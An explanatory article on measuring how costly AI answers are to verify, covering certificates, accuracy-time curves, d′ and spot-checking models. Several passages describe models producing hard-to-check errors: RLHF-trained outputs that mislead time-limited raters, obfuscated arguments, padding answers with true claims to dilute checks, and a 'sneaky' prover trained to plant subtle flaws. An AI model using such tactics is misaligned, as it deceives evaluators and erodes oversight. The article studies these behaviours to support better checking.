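# Measuring Verification Cost and Detecting Strategic Complexity

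## What verification cost is and why true answers can still be hard to check

Verification cost is the time, or for a machine the computation, needed to decide whether an answer is correct. The evaluator makes that decision, and the producer gives the answer and its explanation; either can be a person or an AI model. Verification cost matters when evaluators have less time or skill than thorough checking requires, as when a referee reads a long proof or a programmer reviews several hundred lines of machine-written code. A true answer can then be of little use, because the evaluator can't distinguish it from a false one with the time and skill they have. Some of this difficulty is inherent in the subject matter. A better explanation would remove the rest, but a producer who benefits from weak checking may not want to write one.

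A producer can state the same fact truthfully in ways that take an evaluator different amounts of work to check. Suppose the fact is that 8,051 is composite, which means that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. If she writes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the evaluator has one multiplication to do. She can instead list the 24 prime numbers from 2 to 89 and state that at least one of them divides 8,051 exactly, without saying which. That is also true, because any composite number below 8,100 has a prime factor below 90, but an evaluator who works up the list needs 23 divisions to find that 83 is a factor. If the list is in random order, he needs 12.5 divisions on average. If she writes only "8,051 is composite", he must think of a method before he can start checking.

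In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls being asked to factor 8,051 in a school mathematics contest around 1960, with five minutes and no calculator. He was sure he could try every divisor up to about 90 in that time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, began dividing too late and missed the problem. The shortcut was that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

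Production cost is the time or computation needed to produce an answer, which for the young Pomerance was more than five minutes. The verification cost is probably under a minute for someone who has the two factors on paper. The gap widens quickly with larger numbers. In 1984 a Cray computer took 32 hours to factor the 76-digit number 2²⁵¹ − 1, but any computer can multiply its five factors back together in an instant.

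Checking a claim can also take more work than producing it. Once a producer knows the factors, she can write the bare claim in a few seconds, but the evaluator has to repeat the whole search. Often more than one evaluator has to do this. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers, where the author structures an argument once and every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A hundred readers working through the unmarked list would do 2,300 divisions in total, when a hundred multiplications would have been enough if the producer had given the factors.

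### Certificates

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the computation they require. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, calls an object like the numbers on the plaque a certificate, meaning a string that a fast procedure can use to confirm a yes answer. For the claim that a number *a* is composite, the certificate is a number *b*, and the procedure checks that *b* lies strictly between 1 and *a* and divides *a*. "Fast" here means polynomial time, a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates of this kind. The class P contains those that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most theorists believe that NP is the larger class, which would mean that for some problems checking an answer takes less computation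 than finding one. *P vs NP*, an introductory page from the Clay Mathematics Institute, notes that nobody has proved this for any problem in NP.

How much a certificate saves depends on the exact question. Mathematicians have shown that the composite numbers are in P, so a computer can confirm that a large number is composite without seeing a divisor, but finding the divisors still seems to be hard. Some truths may have no short certificate. Cook's example is the tautologies, formulas of logic that are true whatever truth values their variables take. A standard conjecture, that NP differs from coNP (the class of complements of NP problems), is equivalent to the statement that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies. If the conjecture holds, some true answers have only long proofs, which clearer writing cannot shorten.

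A certificate also settles only the statement it certifies. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) discuss OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. They write that formal verification can establish that a proof follows from an encoded statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind.

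Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, not how many minutes a computation takes. Cook remarks that a program requiring *n*¹⁰⁰ steps could never run even on an input of size 10. The theory makes it very plausible that checking an answer can take far less work than finding one, but how much work a particular reader needs to check a particular document has to be measured.

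### Cost for whom, and at what accuracy

Measuring verification cost requires fixing the evaluator and the required accuracy as well as the text. Let *A*(*t*) be the share of a class of answers that a stated kind of evaluator judges correctly when given at most time *t* for each answer. The verification cost at accuracy α is the smallest *t* for which *A*(*t*) ≥ α. This cost varies between evaluators, even for the same answer. A reader who notices that 8,051 is 49 short of 8,100 can confirm the bare claim in seconds, while one who has forgotten long division may never manage it. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe the same thing in research, where a claim that an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days. The cost also depends on the required accuracy, since an evaluator who only needs to be right 60 percent of the time can usually stop much sooner than one who needs 99 percent.

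*Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare* (Luberisse, 2025), a single-author preprint, also defines verification cost relative to a population of evaluators, a distribution of claims and a checking protocol. It measures the cost as the expected number of human steps plus a weighted amount of machine time. An average like this needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy requirement, because evaluators who give up early also lower the average.

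No count based on the text alone can measure verification cost. The bare claim about 8,051 is three words long and would score well on any readability formula that rewards short words and sentences, yet it takes the most work to check of the three versions. Adding the factors lengthens the text but makes the claim quicker to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi similarly warn against inferring checking time from length, because a brief response may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

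People keep using counts such as words per sentence because they are easy to make. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) cites a Swiss newspaper's finding that sentences in a text from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, average 25.7 words, against 21 in a general corpus of British English. The finding concerns reading, and although longer sentences may well go with slower checking, sentence length is only a proxy for verification cost until somebody times the checking.

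### False acceptance and false rejection

An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake. False acceptance means judging an incorrect answer to be correct, and false rejection means judging a correct answer to be incorrect.

The number 8,053 is prime, so a producer who calls it composite and offers the same 24 trial divisors in support is wrong. But suppose the evaluator has time to try only ten of the divisors on each number. All ten leave a remainder for both 8,053 and 8,051, so he cannot tell which claim is true. If he accepts whatever he cannot fault, he falsely accepts the claim about 8,053, and if he rejects whatever he cannot confirm, he falsely rejects the claim about 8,051. His accuracy on the pair is 50 percent either way, and it stays there until he has time for the 23rd division.

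The same limit on what an evaluator can check can leave him unable to confirm a true answer or refute a false one. The two problems need different remedies because a producer with a true answer can usually help by explaining it better, while a producer with a false one has a strong incentive not to.

Misinformation includes many false answers of this sort. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven language models and seven prompting methods to generate 5,880 false or misleading articles. Some of the fabricated claims cited real institutions and government agencies, and a fact-checking agent could not settle them without consulting experts or using non-public data. Checking with such agents cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating the articles. The benchmark's main scores, however, are ratings from 1 to 5 on dimensions that include expected verification effort.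 The human raters saw only the text and could not search, so the scores reflect how hard an article looks to check, which is another proxy. Research on debate between AI systems describes an even harder case, the obfuscated argument. People know that its conclusion is false, but neither its author nor its opponent can feasibly find the flawed step.

It is tempting to think that a rule against false statements would take care of most of this. Such a rule does forbid the claim about 8,053, at least if someone eventually finds out. It permits all three presentations of 8,051, and it sets no limit on how much further the producer may go. She could replace the 24 primes with all 8,049 whole numbers from 2 to 8,050 and truthfully announce that exactly two of them divide 8,051. (Players in some laboratory games have a similar freedom: they must disclose a true number but may present it as a long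 sum.)

A sensible evaluator would ignore the longer list and try the primes himself, so no presentation can make him do more work than his own best method requires. This limit protects him well on small problems, but much less when the claim is that a number of several hundred digits has a divisor below a given bound, a kind of problem that Cook thinks is unlikely to be in P.

To limit verification cost, a rule has to require more than truth. For example, it could require a producer who claims that a number is composite to supply a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. The evaluator could check any proposed divisor with one division, and nobody could supply one for the false claim that 8,053 is composite, because 8,053 is prime. Unfortunately, in most subjects there is no evidence as good as a divisor for a rule to require.

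### Necessary, incidental and strategic complexity

Necessary complexity cannot be removed without losing content the evaluator needs. Incidental complexity can be removed, and it is not there because anyone gains from making checking harder. It usually comes from poor writing. Strategic complexity can also be removed, but it is there because the producer gains when checking is harder, or because training rewarded the producer for outputs that were harder to check.

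The first half of this division has a forerunner in software engineering. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks sorts the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Registers, branches and other machine details are accidental. A high-level language spares the programmer from dealing with them, and Brooks says that complexity was "never inherent in the program at all". Much of a program's complexity is harder to classify because it comes from having to fit interfaces that other people designed, often arbitrarily. Brooks counts it as essential because no redesign of the program alone can remove it, though presumably a redesign of the interfaces could.

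What is necessary depends on what is held fixed, which for an explanation includes the question it answers. The 22 failed divisions by primes below 83 are unnecessary for showing that 8,051 is composite, but they are the evidence that 83 is its smallest prime factor.

"Strategic" is the more ambiguous word, because it can mean that the producer planned the complexity, that training selected for it, or only that it happens to benefit the producer.

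Economic models usually assume that complexity is planned. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, a designer knows whether a product is good or bad and chooses to make it simpler or more complex. An agent then learns about the product imperfectly, with a precision that depends on the designer's choice and on factors the designer can't control, such as the product's inherent complexity and the agent's ability. Good products can be the complex ones. If the agent would accept a good product anyway, its designer may complicate it, because noisy information could only lead the agent to reject it. In their example, a good policy maker has enough support for a tax reform and complicates the text to avoid the risk that voters misread it. If the agent would otherwise reject a bad product, its designer may simplify it and hope the agent misreads it. So even deliberate complexity is weak evidence that an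 answer is wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly, generally using an automatic reward that imitates their ratings. If raters miss hard-to-check errors more often than obvious ones, training can favour hard-to-check errors whether or not the model represents anything like an aim to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers, whether or not the model planned it. They reported that evaluators working under time limits accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF.

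That evidence is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems for one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

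Complexity is merely profitable, rather than strategic, when the producer gains from it but the gain does not explain why it is there. An example is a muddled writer whose muddle happens to discourage critics. One result from Wen and colleagues may be another example, if it holds up at all. On their programming task, the trained model wrote less readable programs, which are presumably harder for a person to check. But the training reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest unit tests, and readability does not affect whether it passes. On their question-answering task, the reward models imitated human judgements, so an answer could in principle earn reward by being hard to fault. Complexity that training selects in this way counts as strategic under the definition above, as does complexity that a producer plans.

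This is why measuring excess complexity and attributing it to strategy are separate tasks. Measuring it requires a reference explanation, which gives the same answer and the same necessary content in a form that is easy to check. Excess verification cost is the effort needed to check the given explanation minus the effort needed to check the reference to the same accuracy. For the unmarked list of primes, the reference is 83 × 97, and the excess is the time for 23 divisions minus the time for one multiplication.

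That subtraction gives the same result whether the list came from a student who forgot to underline 83 or from a contestant who hoped the judge would run out of time. Telling the two apart requires evidence about whether the producer stood to gain from slow checking, or was rewarded for it in training, and whether the list gets shorter when the gain is removed. Without this evidence, a large excess may just be carelessness. The measurement is still needed when the motive is known, because a producer with an obvious reason to obstruct may still have written an explanation that nobody could make simpler.

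## Measuring how accuracy rises with checking time

To find a verification cost, an experimenter has to estimate enough of the accuracy-time curve to see where it crosses the target accuracy. Timed studies of AI-written answers have used limits such as 45 seconds, or 3 to 10 minutes, but a result at one limit gives only one point on the curve and doesn't show whether another minute would have helped. Psychologists have plotted curves like this for decades, mostly for decisions that take less than a few seconds. Much of their method also works for people checking documents, but those experiments cost a good deal more.

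### Running the experiment

The experimenter first chooses the evaluators. For people, this means fixing their training and whether they may use a search engine, a calculator or an AI assistant. For a model, it means fixing the version, the prompt, the tools and a unit of computation, such as the number of tokens (pieces of text) it may generate.

The experiment next needs a set of answers, half correct and half incorrect. The simplest way to match them is to use one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, similar in length, style and apparent confidence. Without matching, evaluators can score well without checking anything, for instance if the incorrect answers tend to be shorter. Each evaluator should see only one answer from a pair, because picking the better of two answers is easier than judging one alone. The errors should be ones that the producer makes itself, since planted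 errors may be easier or harder to find.

The labels for which answers are correct need to come from a more reliable source than the evaluators, such as an answer key, a formal proof or experts with far more time. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, an evaluator who never makes a mistake will appear 95 percent accurate. Labels from an AI judge are cheap but risky. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for a judge's errors when estimating what share of a model's answers are correct. If the judge accepts a share *s* of the correct answers, a share *a* of the incorrect ones and a share *q* of all answers, the true share of correct answers is (*q* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). This corrects the total but doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong, and the accuracy-time experiment requires identifying them.

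The experimenter then assigns time budgets in random order, because if everyone works from the shortest budget to the longest, improvement from practice looks like improvement from time. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of the psychological methods, Heitz (2014) advises measuring how long people take with no limit and choosing budgets that span somewhat more than that range. Very short budgets make people guess, and very long ones have no effect. Three budgets are enough to describe the curve mathematically, and five to eight are common.

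In document checking, a person who has read an answer can't come to it fresh at a second time budget, so different people have to judge it at different budgets. This doesn't apply to a model, which can start afresh each time. Suppose the budgets are 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 minutes, and each evaluator judges twelve answers, two at each budget. That takes up to 92 minutes per person. Fifty evaluators would provide 100 judgements at each budget, for up to 77 hours of work.

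The experiment in *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* collected 60 judgements from each participant at each of six time windows. The longest window was 4.2 seconds, and all 360 judgements took one person about 15 minutes at most, not counting breaks. Psychologists can therefore fit a separate curve for each participant, whereas researchers studying document checking will usually have to fit one curve per group.

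For each answer, the experimenter records the judgement, the evaluator's confidence and the time used. Evaluators must accept or reject when time runs out, even if they are guessing, because letting them skip answers would remove the hardest ones from the data.

Confidence helps to separate guesses from partial knowledge. Accuracy of 60 percent at two minutes could mean that every evaluator has a weak indication of the truth, or that one in five has finished checking and is always right while the others toss a coin. In the second case, someone who could identify the evaluators who had finished could rely on them completely. Psychologists once proposed a mixture of guesses and finished decisions as a general explanation of why haste lowers accuracy. Heitz describes an experiment by Swensson in which accuracy on a difficult task still varied with response time after the analysis excluded likely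 guesses, which is evidence that the mixture is not the whole explanation.

But reported confidence can't replace the labels. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, and found that all eight were overconfident on average. The largest gap between average confidence and accuracy was almost 60 percentage points.

The last steps are to fit a curve to the results and read off the verification cost at the target accuracy.

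### Deadlines and free stopping

When the experimenter assigns deadlines at random, the answers at each deadline are equally hard on average, so a difference in accuracy reflects the time allowed. Letting evaluators stop when they like is simpler, but difficulty then affects both their accuracy and the time they take. Suppose evaluators spend 2 minutes on easy answers and judge 95 percent of them correctly, but spend 12 minutes on hard ones and judge 60 percent correctly. A plot of accuracy against time taken then slopes downward, even if extra time improved their judgement of every answer.

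Heitz demonstrates the problem with simulated data. He made accuracy rise from 50 to 70 to 90 percent across three successively longer deadlines. Within a single deadline, accuracy could rise, stay level or fall as responses became slower, depending on whether he had made the errors faster than the correct responses, equally fast or slower. Verification cost concerns the change in accuracy between deadlines. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* traces the distinction to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who in 1977 called the relation between conditions the macro-trade-off and the relation within one condition the micro-trade-off.

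Free stopping also produces almost no data for the early part of the curve, because people without a time limit tend to respond once they feel confident, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out.

Free stopping measures how long evaluators choose to spend, which may be well below the verification cost. That choice depends on what they stand to gain. In a scheme by Fitts that Heitz reproduces, participants in the accuracy condition lost 0.5 points for a fast wrong response and 0.1 for a slow correct one, and in the speed condition the penalties were swapped. The penalties shifted both speed and accuracy, even without verbal instructions. Evaluators paid per answer will probably be quicker and less careful than evaluators paid for correct judgements.

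An evaluator who knows the deadline can plan for it, perhaps by going straight to the conclusion. Psychologists avoid this with a response signal, a tone that sounds at an unpredictable moment, when the evaluator must judge immediately. Heitz reports that in a direct comparison, deadlines and response signals gave surprisingly similar curves, with somewhat lower performance under the signal. The difference may well be larger for documents, where there is more to plan. Announced deadlines fit the definition of verification cost better, since a reviewer who has ten minutes usually knows that in advance.

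A compromise is to let evaluators decide when to stop on most answers and interrupt them with a signal on the rest. This shows both when people would naturally stop and how much they know before then. Heitz calls the method response time (RT) titration and considers it superior in many ways to using the response signal alone, although participants need training to respond promptly when the rarer signal comes.

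Someone allowed ten minutes may finish in four. Psychologists usually plot accuracy against the average time used in each condition, while verification cost as defined here refers to the time allowed. A study can easily report both times, but its analysis should not regroup the answers by time used, because that brings back the problem with free stopping.

### Discrimination and the habit of saying yes

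Accuracy depends partly on how readily an evaluator accepts answers. Suppose Ann accepts 75 percent of the correct answers and 25 percent of the incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, her accuracy is 75 percent. Ben accepts 91 percent of the correct answers and 50 percent of the incorrect ones, so his accuracy on the same mix is about 70 percent. Ben's lower accuracy may only reflect a greater willingness to accept answers, rather than a worse ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

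Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d*′ ("d prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and *F*, the false acceptance rate, is the share of incorrect answers that the evaluator accepts. The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point below which that proportion of the standard normal curve lies (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.75) = 0.67 and *z*(0.25) = −0.67. Ann's *d*′ is 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35 if the *z* values aren't rounded first, and Ben's is 1.34 − 0 = 1.34, so they discriminate almost equally well.

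The formula assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how likely it is to be correct. These impressions form two bell curves, one for correct answers and one, centred lower on the scale, for incorrect answers. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is *d*′. The evaluator accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both *H* and *F*, but *d*′ stays the same because the curves don't move. An evaluator who accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often has a *d*′ of 0, whether they accept a tenth of them or nine tenths. The formula makes *d*′ fully independent of the threshold only if the two curves have the same width. If incorrect answers vary more in how plausible they look, *d*′ will change somewhat with the threshold.

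Raw accuracy is even less informative when the answers being judged are mostly correct or mostly wrong. In Choi and colleagues' experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 was 84 percent accurate at judging answers by GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81 percent accurate. To measure how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, Choi and colleagues subtract its false acceptance rate from the share of correct answers it accepts. They find that this difference varies much more between judges than accuracy does.

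A small sample can make *d*′ infinite, as when an evaluator accepts none of ten incorrect answers and *F* is therefore 0. The usual remedy is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts for correct answers, and the same to the counts for incorrect answers, before calculating the rates.

*d*′ is the right scale for fitting the curve, but people relying on the evaluator also need the two error rates at each budget. A hospital that uses an evaluator to screen treatment advice might tolerate Ann's rate of false acceptances but not Ben's, even though their *d*′ is the same.

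### The speed-accuracy function

Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, give the function that psychologists commonly fit to such data, citing Wickelgren's 1977 paper. In the notation used here it is

*d*′(*t*) = *L*(1 − exp(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))) for *t* > *t*₀, and *d*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise.

- *t* is the time the evaluator has, in minutes.
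- *d*′(*t*) is how well the evaluator discriminates after that time.
- *t*₀ is the starting delay, up to which the evaluator does no better than chance. Reading the question would be part of it.
- *L* is the limit that *d*′ approaches with unlimited time.
- *b* is the rate of improvement per minute. Each minute closes a fraction 1 − exp(−*b*) of the remaining distance to *L*, where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x* and *e* is about 2.718.

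A hypothetical evaluator has *L* = 2, *b* = 0.2 per minute and *t*₀ = 1 minute. Each minute after the first closes about 18 percent of the remaining gap between *d*′ and *L*. If the evaluator is unbiased, meaning that false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, accuracy is Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ, the inverse of *z*, converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. At 3 minutes, *d*′ = 2(1 − exp(−0.4)) = 0.66, so accuracy is Φ(0.33), or about 63 percent.

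| Time allowed (minutes) | *d*′ | Accuracy if unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 63% |
| 6.6 | 1.35 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 80% |
| 20 | 1.96 | 84% |

To find the verification cost at accuracy α, set Φ(*d*′/2) equal to α and solve for time:

*t* = *t*₀ − (1/*b*) ln(1 − 2*z*(α)/*L*)

For α = 0.75, 2*z*(α) is 1.349, and dividing by *L* gives 0.6745. The natural logarithm of 1 − 0.6745 is −1.122. Dividing that by −0.2 gives 5.6, and adding the one-minute delay gives about 6.6 minutes.

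The last few points of accuracy take a long time to gain. This evaluator needs 10.2 minutes to reach 80 percent and 27 minutes to reach 84 percent. It can never reach 85 percent, because *d*′ stays below 2 and accuracy therefore stays below Φ(1), or 84.1 percent. For a target that is out of reach, the formula requires the logarithm of zero or a negative number, which is undefined. If *L* were 1.2, accuracy would level off just below 73 percent, so even 75 percent would be impossible. In general, a target α can be reached only if *L* is greater than 2*z*(α), which is 1.35 for 75 percent and 2.56 for 90 percent.

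A curve with three separate parameters is useful mainly because two explanations can give the same accuracy at five minutes for different reasons. Those differences matter when an experimenter compares an explanation with its reference to find the excess verification cost. A long preamble before the first checkable claim would increase *t*₀. Badly ordered steps might lower *b*. If the explanation omits something the evaluator needs and can't supply, *L* falls and more time won't make up for it.

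Heitz describes an experiment in which he and Engle compared how accurately people with high and low working memory identified a letter surrounded by distracting ones, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the difficult trials, both groups' accuracy rose from near chance to about the same final level as the deadlines lengthened, but it rose faster in the high-memory group. An experiment with a single deadline could have found a large difference or none, depending on the deadline chosen.

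Some formulas don't allow for an upper limit on accuracy below 100 percent. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fits the proportion of correct responses directly, with a curve that starts at 50 percent and approaches 100 percent. That may be reasonable for a simple perceptual judgement, but for document checking the same curve would give a finite verification cost for every target below 100 percent, including targets that the evaluators could never reach. Estimating the upper limit from the data as well avoids this problem.

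The exponential shape is an assumption. Ivanoff and colleagues quote Wickelgren's warning that "no one knows the correct mathematical form" of the function for any cognitive process, and that the exponential was only an example. They add that accuracy just after the starting delay sometimes rises more slowly than an exponential curve does.

Averaging across evaluators is another reason for caution with documents. The accuracy of the man dividing 8,051 by primes jumps from 50 percent to 100 percent at the 23rd division. If a group of such people divide at different speeds, their average accuracy rises smoothly, and an exponential may fit it well even though nobody in the group improves gradually. The fitted curve still predicts the group's accuracy at a given budget, but it doesn't reliably show what one evaluator knows halfway through.

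Estimates of the checking time needed to reach a given accuracy are also less precise than estimates of accuracy. With 100 judgements at one time budget, an accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. On the invented curve, 70 percent accuracy takes 4.7 minutes and 80 percent takes 10.2, so an error of five points can change the estimated time by several minutes. Fitting all the budgets together makes the estimate more precise, but judgements by the same person or of the same answer are not independent, so the interval around the estimated time has to allow for that.

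### Evaluators who never reach the target

Some evaluators will still be below the target accuracy at the longest time budget. Suppose an experiment with budgets of up to 20 minutes has enough data to estimate how long each of ten evaluators needs to reach 75 percent accuracy. Seven reach it, at 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 minutes, and three don't reach it within 20 minutes. The average for the seven is 7.3 minutes, but it leaves out the evaluators who missed the target. Counting those three as 20 minutes each raises the average to 11.1 minutes, which is still too low because 20 minutes was not enough for them.

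Statisticians call observations like these three right-censored, because we know only that each value is above 20 minutes. The median time to reach the target is 8.5 minutes, no matter how long the three would have taken. A fair report would include both that median and the fact that 30 percent of the evaluators did not reach the target within 20 minutes. If more than half had failed to reach it, we would know only that the median exceeds 20 minutes.

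Standard methods for censored data, such as those used for survival times, can use these observations without inventing values for them. But many of the models assume that every evaluator would eventually reach the target accuracy, and an evaluator whose *L* is too low would not. If accuracy is still rising at 20 minutes, a longer experiment might find the verification cost. If accuracy has been level since 8 minutes and even the top of the plausible range for *L* is below 1.35, it is better to conclude that no amount of checking time would be enough for that evaluator.

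A curve for the whole group doesn't show this variation. Average accuracy can cross the 75 percent target even if some evaluators never reach it, because others are far above it. The resulting verification cost is correct for someone who picks an evaluator at random from the group, but the evaluator they pick may not reach 75 percent accuracy.

### Checking only some of the claims

The speed-accuracy function treats an answer as a single thing to judge. Long answers often contain dozens of claims, and a busy evaluator may check a few of them thoroughly and leave the rest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model an evaluator who picks *b* of the *n* claims at random and checks each one perfectly. The answer passes if none of the checked claims is false. (In this model *b* is a number of claims, not the rate in the earlier formula.)

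Suppose *f* of the claims are false. There are C(*n*, *b*) equally likely ways to choose *b* claims from *n*, and C(*n* − *f*, *b*) of these contain no false claim. The probability of missing every false claim is therefore

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

With two false claims, *q* simplifies to (*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). If the evaluator checks five of 10 claims, *q* is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 22 percent, so he catches at least one false claim 78 percent of the time. If he checks five of 80, *q* is (75 × 74)/(80 × 79), or 88 percent, so he catches at least one only 12 percent of the time. A producer could turn the first case into the second by adding 70 true claims that are no harder to check than the original 10.

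The evaluator wants to know how likely it is that an answer that passes is reliable. Suppose that 100 of 200 answers are entirely true and the other 100 each contain two false claims. All 100 true answers pass. If each answer makes 10 claims and the evaluator checks five, about 22 of the others also pass, so 100 of the 122 that pass are reliable, or 82 percent. If each answer makes 80 claims and the evaluator still checks five, about 88 of the others pass, and the reliable share falls to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent before any checking.

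In symbols, if *p* is the probability that an answer is reliable before anyone checks it, the probability after a pass is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Bańka and Chudziak call this the Predictive Value of Pass. To make it at least *r*, the evaluator needs enough checks to bring *q* down to

*p*(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *p*)*r*)

or less. For *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8 this works out at 0.25. With 10 claims, four checks leave *q* at 33 percent and five bring it to 22 percent, so the required budget is five. With 80 claims, 39 checks leave it at 26 percent and 40 bring it just below 25, so the required budget is 40. Raising the target to 0.9 increases the budgets to 7 and 53. (A target of 0.8 makes sense when accepting an unreliable answer does four times as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good.)

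The required budget also depends heavily on the number of false claims. For *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8 the formula gives these numbers of checks:

| False claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 19 |

An answer with one false claim takes the most work to screen. An evaluator does not know in advance how many false claims an answer contains, so he has to decide the smallest number that would matter to him. The table also shows that the budget grows in proportion to length. For long answers, Bańka and Chudziak approximate the budget as *b* ≈ (*n*/*f*) ln(1/*q*). This formula gives the same proportional growth but overstates the budget when the evaluator has to check a large share of the claims. For two false claims among 80, it gives 56 checks instead of 40.

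They tested the model on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of factual claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. For each setting they assembled 1,000 reliable answers from supported claims and 1,000 unreliable ones with one, two or five unsupported claims mixed in, and simulated 20 checks of each. On FEVEROUS, with two unsupported claims and five checks, lengthening the answers from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unreliable answers that passed from 22.0 percent to 88.0 percent. The probability that a passing answer was reliable fell from 0.820 to 0.532. When unsupported claims stayed at about a fifth of the total, that probability fell only from 0.819 to 0.761.

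These figures match the formula closely, but they almost had to, because the simulated evaluator drew claims at random and read their labels instead of checking them. The test confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether people or models check claims in this way. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not evaluate human fact-checking, automatic checkers or answers actually written by a language model.

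The perfect checker in this model takes no time and never makes a mistake, so the model leaves out what the accuracy-time curve measures. Suppose instead that the checker is the invented evaluator with *L* = 2, who spends 10 minutes on each claim and is right about 80 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If he checks five of 10 claims and rejects the answer whenever one of them seems false, a fully reliable answer passes with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. An answer with two false claims passes 12 percent of the time. He spends 50 minutes on each answer and rejects two thirds of the reliable ones. An answer that passes has a 73 percent chance of being reliable, compared with 82 percent for the perfect checker. Checking more claims would make him reject even more of the reliable answers.

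The model also treats all claims as equally important and assumes that the answer divides neatly into claims. A mathematical proof can fail even if every statement in it is true, because one statement may not follow from the others. An evaluator who looks up each statement separately will miss this. A skilled reviewer could probably do better than random selection by starting with the suspicious claims, but a producer who knows what looks suspicious could put the errors elsewhere. Random selection protects against this, because the producer can make an error less likely to be drawn only by adding more claims.

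Even an evaluator who never rejects a true claim can be too unskilled to reach the required reliability, however many claims he checks. Suppose he has a 50% chance of recognising each false claim he examines, independently of the others. If he checks every claim in an answer with two false ones, he misses both a quarter of the time, which is the most that a reliability of 0.8 allows. He therefore has to check every claim, whereas a perfect checker needs to check only five out of 10, or 40 out of 80. If he recognises fewer than half of the false claims, checking everything is not enough.

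## What timed checking experiments have found

Two experiments from 2024 tested how well people check AI-written answers under a time limit. Both compared a model's answers before and after training and used a single deadline for each task. They found that some kinds of training make answers harder to judge in the time allowed, although the second experiment has serious problems. Later studies have varied the time or computation available to evaluators, which were mostly models.

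### Training a model to satisfy a weaker one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a large model to write solutions that a small model can check would also make the solutions easier for people to check. Their method, developed at OpenAI, builds on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The large model, called the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems, and the small one, called the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. Both belong to the GPT-4 family, but the prover's pretraining took about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

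The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it is instructed to write a solution that explains every step. In the sneaky role, it is also instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

Each round of training begins with a new verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. At first the sneaky prover easily finds errors that fool the verifier. Those errors are added to the next verifier's examples, so the same trick stops working and the sneaky prover takes longer to find another.

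The reward that worked best compares the verifier's scores for solutions to the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and their scores are 2, 1, 0 and −3 after subtracting the average score. The last two earn −1 whether or not they are correct, because they are no more convincing than average. The first earns 2 if correct and −2 if incorrect. In the sneaky role, the signs flip for solutions with above-average scores, so an incorrect solution with a score of 2 earns 2.

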